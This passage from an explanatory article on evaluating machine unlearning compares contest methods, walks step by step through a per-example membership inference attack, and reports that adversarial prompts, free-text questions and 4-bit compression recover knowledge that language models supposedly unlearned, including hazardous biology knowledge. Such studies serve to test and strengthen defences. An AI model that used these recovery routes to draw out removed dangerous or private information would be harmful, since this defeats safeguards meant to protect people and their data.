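For each combination, Cadet and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the methods into best, average and worst groups. They ranked the methods mainly by how often they were in the best group. They also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both measures. The table gives the results for the contest entries and Finetune. The number in brackets is how many times out of nine each method was in the best group.

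| Method | Contest rank | Retention deviation | Indiscernibility | Times on frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | 1 | 4th (6) | 5th (5) | 1 |
| Kookmin | 2 | 1st (8) | 1st (9) | 0 |
| Seif | 3 | 3rd (7) | 2nd (7) | 4 |
| Sebastian | 4 | 2nd (7) | 3rd (6) | 2 |
| Convolution Transpose | 5 | 3rd (7) | 1st (9) | 3 |
| Amnesiacs | 6 | 3rd (7) | 2nd (7) | 1 |
| Sun | 7 | 7th (2) | 2nd (7) | 0 |
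| Finetune | – | 1st (8) | 3rd (6) | 3 |

Fanchuan's ranks of 4th and 5th make it look better than it was, because tied methods share a rank. Six methods beat it on retention deviation and nine on indiscernibility, including all six other contest entries. Finetune, which had the lowest *F* in the organizers' analysis, tied for first on retention deviation and beat Fanchuan on both measures.

Kookmin came first on both measures (tied with Finetune on one and Convolution Transpose on the other). It did well in nearly every combination but was never on the Pareto frontier, because some other method always beat it on both measures. On UTKFace, for example, Finetune had a lower deviation (0.04 against 0.08) and a higher indiscernibility (1.00 against 0.96). Cadet and colleagues recommend Kookmin for its consistency, which makes sense for someone who has to choose a method before seeing how it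 performs on their data, though testing several first may well turn up a better one.

They also tried a stronger attack, which tests each example separately, on the methods that had done best. Kookmin and Convolution Transpose still did well. This matters because the stronger attack is closer to the contest's, but they ran it only on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18.

It would be tempting to conclude that the contest picked the wrong winner, but too many things changed at once:

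- **The measure.** *Deep Unlearn* compares accuracies and uses a simple attack for its main ranking, whereas the contest compared the outputs of hundreds of models on each photograph.
- **The data and networks.** Four of the five datasets contain no faces, and four of the nine combinations use a transformer.
- **The forget set.** Cadet and colleagues chose 10% of the training examples at random, whereas the contest's forget set was much smaller and grouped by person.
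- **The tuning.** They tried 300 settings for each method in each combination and chose those that did best on accuracy and the simple attack. The contest entries had originally been tuned for *F*.

Hyperparameter tuning may explain much of Finetune's rise. The contest ran Finetune with fixed settings, one epoch at a low learning rate, while Cadet and colleagues trained it for several epochs and searched for the best settings. On UTKFace, the simple attack was right 69% of the time on the original model and 50% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed everything this attack could detect, though the contest's attack might have detected more.

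The type of network explains part of Fanchuan's fall. On the ResNet-18 alone, Fanchuan tied with Kookmin for second place on retention deviation and came third on indiscernibility. But Finetune still ranked above it on both, so the transformer can't be the whole explanation. Finding the rest would require changing the measure, the data, the forget set and the tuning one at a time.

A small, preliminary test on one dataset outside image classification also put Kookmin ahead of Fanchuan. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on a model that predicts grocery purchases, which had to forget customers' purchases of alcohol or meat. Kookmin did slightly better in most cases and stayed closer to the retrained model, while Fanchuan was faster. A modified version of a method designed for recommender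 systems beat both.

### Later use of the contest's score

Later researchers, including some who helped design the contest's measures, have often chosen measures that require less computation. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), two of whom co-wrote the contest analysis, describe it in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* as evidence that unlearning methods can be brittle across networks and datasets. Their own benchmark, which doesn't include the contest entries, uses two scores that combine accuracy on the retain and test sets with a measure of forgetting. One score measures forgetting by the accuracy gap and the other by a simple membership inference attack. Neither requires hundreds of retrained models, but the contest analysis found that the accuracy gap tracks *F* poorly.

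In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) reused the contest's score, starting from the organizers' published code. They tested whether unlearning could skip examples that had hardly affected the model. On CIFAR-10, Fanchuan's *F* was 0.0191 on the full forget set and 0.0213 when they first removed the examples whose influence fell in the bottom 60% of the training data. The difference was within the margin of error.

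Kleiman and colleagues used only 20 pairs of models, compared with the contest's 512, so the smallest nonzero error rate is 1/20 and the largest finite epsilon is ln 19 ≈ 2.94. If they kept the contest's points scale, any image with a finite epsilon would score at least 0.031, so an average of 0.019 means that the attack separated the two groups of models perfectly for many of the images. Their scores can't be compared with those on the contest's leaderboard, and a test this small could easily miss a real difference between methods.

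They switched to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the contest's face data, CASIA-SURF, was no longer available for free and licensing restrictions prevented them from using it. The organizers' code is public, but outside researchers can't repeat the original ranking without the photographs. Without them, they can only test whether the ranking holds on other data, and the organizers had already found that it changes there.

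## What a claim of forgetting would have to show

Saying that a model has forgotten something can mean that a particular person's data no longer affect the model, or that the model no longer has some dangerous knowledge. The contest provides evidence only about the first claim. Someone who asks for deletion wants the model to be as it would have been without their data, which retraining provides. The second claim is about what the model can do, regardless of which documents it learned from, and needs a different test.

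### One person's data

Because the contest's score was an average over the forget set, Triantafillou and colleagues also looked at the photographs one at a time. They added up each photograph's epsilons under twelve unlearning methods. The largest measurable epsilon was about 6, so the highest possible total was about 72. Some photographs had low totals, but others came close to 72, which means that all twelve methods failed almost completely for the people in them.

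For many people, though, how well their photographs are forgotten depends on the method. Some photographs were hard for both Sebastian and Kookmin, but the hardest ones for Sebastian and Forget, the two methods with the highest forgetting quality, were mostly different. L1 Sparse, SalUn and Random Label each left a high epsilon on a cluster of photographs that Sebastian handled better. Two methods with similar averages can therefore fail different people. The organizers describe this analysis as preliminary, and it doesn't explain what makes a photograph hard to forget.

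A weak test can hide such failures altogether. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class, which gave them 10,240 unlearned models to attack. Their simple attack used one rule for all images. Their stronger attack built a separate rule for each image:

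1. Collect 128 models that unlearned the image and 128 that never trained on it.
2. Record each model's confidence in the correct class, rescaled as in the contest, and fit a bell curve to each group.
3. Take the confidence *x* of the model under attack and calculate *p* = *U*(*x*)/(*U*(*x*) + *N*(*x*)), where *U* and *N* are the heights of the "unlearned" and "never trained" curves at *x*. If *p* is above one half, guess that the image was in the training data.

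For example, suppose the curves are centred on 3 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's value is 3. The first curve is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as the second there, so *p* is about 0.88 and the attack guesses that the image was in the training data.

Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or L1 Sparse, the two strongest methods, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting. But the stronger attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times the simple attack's. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so a simple attack may be good enough for choosing a method even when it's too weak to show that the method works. The contest's own attack avoided this weakness by examining each photograph separately.

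Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning can harm people who never asked for deletion. They attacked retain-set images before and after unlearning, and with NegGrad+ the attack did better afterwards on nearly 70% of them. They think this is because many methods train further on the retain set, which makes overfitting more likely. Nearly all the leading contest entries also train further on the retain set. The contest's final score couldn't have detected the harm, because it included accuracy on the retain set but not the results of any attack on it.

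Too much unlearning can make the removed data easier to detect. In a small test on PaLM 2, a Google language model, Hayes and colleagues added random strings, made-up private details and false answers to the fine-tuning data, then tried to make the model unlearn them. With one method, the random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning. Further passes made them easy to detect again because the model's error on them became abnormally large. For the private details and false answers, the accuracy of the stronger of the two detection attacks never dropped below 80%.

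Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that even an attack on each example understates the problem if researchers choose the examples at random, since most of those examples are fairly safe. They attacked especially vulnerable examples instead. Their attack on a method that increases the model's error on the forget set caught at least 20% of the unlearned images while wrongly flagging 1% of images the model had never seen. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, an attack that catches 20% is right only 59.5% of the time overall, but about 95% of the images it flags were in the training data. A company that looked only at the overall accuracy would be reassured, even though the attack had exposed one person in five. The people in the contest's forget set were also chosen at random, so its results may understate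 the risk to the most vulnerable people.

### The cost of checking

A good test of the first claim can take a lot of computing time, as the contest's procedure shows. Testing one method on one forget set requires 512 unlearning runs and 512 retrained models. If each unlearning run takes a fifth as long as retraining, which was roughly the contest's limit, the test takes about as much computing time as 614 retrainings. Each deletion then saves four fifths of a retraining, so a company would have to handle about 770 separate requests before it saved any time overall, or about 510 if unlearning itself took no time.

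This also assumes that one test is valid for all those requests. The order of the methods changed on FEMNIST, which gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Hayes and colleagues doubt that an approximate method can protect all data and all models equally, because different examples need different amounts of unlearning. They tried to stop unlearning each random string at the right moment, but many strings kept changing while the model unlearned the others, and their attack was still right more than 75% of the time. They side with earlier researchers who wanted the guarantee to come from the algorithm itself, as it does in differential privacy. A company could then check that it had followed the procedure and wouldn't need to attack hundreds of models, though its model would be somewhat less accurate.

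### Dangerous knowledge

The contest did not test language models or the removal of dangerous knowledge, so any conclusion about removing knowledge such as how to make biological weapons has to be based on later work.

For this second claim, a retrained model is a poor reference. Retraining a large language model even once may be unaffordable (Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4), let alone hundreds of times. It's also unclear what data to leave out. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests on hazardous knowledge target a broad concept and have no defined forget set. If a developer deleted a hundred papers about a dangerous technique and retrained the model, it might still learn the technique from textbooks or other papers. An unlearning method that matched this retrained model exactly would then get a perfect score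 on the contest's measure but leave the knowledge in place.

Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks that each test part of the problem. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove some of them. Because the facts appear nowhere else, researchers can make a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models learn this material in ordinary training, which makes the test more realistic but leaves researchers without a retrained model for comparison.

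### Which method forgets best

OpenUnlearning is a shared code library with nine unlearning methods, 16 measures and three benchmarks. Dorna and colleagues used it to rank eight of the methods on TOFU with ten of the measures. They grouped the measures into forgetting (how little of the removed text the model can still produce), privacy (how closely the model resembles the reference under membership inference attacks) and utility (how well the model still works). They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. The table shows four methods and the reference.

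| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.69 (4th) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | – |

GradDiff, a close relative of NegGrad+ for language models, ranked last when the score included privacy and first when it didn't. It removes so much that the model no longer behaves like one never trained on the authors, so an attacker can easily tell that something is missing. That is a failure when the aim is to remove a person's data, but it may not matter for dangerous knowledge, since a developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons may not mind if outsiders can detect the removal. The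 two rankings differ partly because they suit different claims of forgetting.

Dorna and colleagues took their ranking procedure from the unlearning contest at SemEval-2025, a language-processing workshop. The contest was about removing sensitive content from language models, and it also combined separate scores for memorization, privacy and utility. With a separate memorization score, a method can gain by forgetting more than a retrained model would, and the privacy score has to offset that gain. The NeurIPS score offered no such gain because its only measure of forgetting was similarity to retrained models.

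### Tests that overstate forgetting

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more ignorant than it is. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) tested twelve unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the biology part of WMDP. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the dangerous text, the model chose the right option 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it had to answer in its own words, 16% of its answers still contained the correct information, compared with 70% before unlearning.

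NPO, which makes the forget-set answers less probable, had almost the same multiple-choice result (28%), but only 2% of its free answers were correct, far fewer than with RMU. Fan and colleagues print an example in which the NPO model repeats a meaningless string. Its scores on unrelated tasks that require written answers also fell much further than RMU's. A low score on dangerous questions can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer write properly, so the test needs harmless questions in the same format.

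Forget quality, the standard score for forgetting on TOFU, has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how the correct answer is worded. It compares the unlearned model with the reference on how probable each makes a correct answer relative to several wrong ones. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the *p*-value from a statistical test of whether the two sets of results differ, so zero is best. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed 1% of the authors from a model, and its forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But in the examples they show, the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answers word for word. TOFU uses a paraphrase as the correct answer. When Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead, the same model scored −31.05.

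The proposed measure, FADE, doesn't depend on prepared answers. The unlearned model and the reference model each generate their own answers to every question, and FADE compares how probable each answer is under the two models. It would be zero if the models were identical. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning. But FADE requires a reference model, so it can't solve the problem for hazardous knowledge.

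More recently, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tried to recover facts about two of TOFU's fictional authors from a small Llama model. Several unlearning methods had a forget quality above 0.91, where 1 is best, yet between 73% and 84% of adversarial prompts still drew out some of the removed information, compared with 87.5% for the model without any unlearning. Asking the questions in other languages recovered very little (about 3%). The test used only 40 questions, and another language model judged the answers, counting even partial leaks. When people checked ten of its decisions, they agreed with seven. Even so, the gap between the high forget quality and the frequent leaks is too large to be explained by a somewhat unreliable judge.

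### Tests that understate forgetting

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a recovery test may teach a model the answers, whereas researchers usually take a successful test to mean that the knowledge was there all along. They took a language model released before TOFU existed and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions it hadn't seen, although it could not have known anything about these invented people beforehand. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn, so a similar improvement in an unlearned model doesn't prove that it remembered anything.

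Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues calculate that one published attack used a prompt long enough to hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the answers it recovered. But the attackers had optimized the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so they could hardly have packed the answers to more than a thousand others into it. A stronger reason to doubt that the attack recovered knowledge is that the same kind of attack reached 53.9% when the model only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The attack may have made the model better at picking letters without restoring much usable knowledge.

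Evaluators can address the objection by running the same recovery test on a reference model that never had the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues do this to judge measures of forgetting. They train both the unlearned model and the reference on the forget set, then divide the reference's gain by the unlearned model's gain. If the reference gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, and the unlearned model's faster relearning suggests that it retained some of the knowledge. Evaluations on WMDP usually lack such a reference. A successful recovery test is still a good reason not to rely on the unlearning, but it is weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

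### What the claim must name

Someone outside the company can check a claim of forgetting only if it specifies the following.

| | One person's data | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | The training examples removed, including any copies | The topic, and the questions that define it |
| **Reference** | Models retrained without those examples, and how many | A model that never had the knowledge, if there is one; otherwise the original model and the score expected from guessing |
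| **Tests** | An attack on each example, and on the retain set | Written answers as well as multiple choice, and recovery attempts with a control where possible |
| **Average and worst case** | The average epsilon and the highest | The average recovery rate and that of the most successful attempt |
| **Settings** | The dataset, type of network, number of original models and range of forget sets | The version of the model, the languages, and any later compression or training |

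The worst case matters most for the first claim, because a person who asks for deletion needs to know whether their own data was forgotten. An average over everyone who asked can't show that.

The settings matter because developers often change a model after testing it. Fan and colleagues measured how much knowledge of some books a model retained after unlearning with NPO. The score rose from 2.1 to 30.3 when they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way of making models cheaper to run. On WMDP, the same compression left the NPO model's multiple-choice score unchanged at 28%. A claim tested on the uncompressed model may therefore hold for the compressed one, but the developer has to test both.
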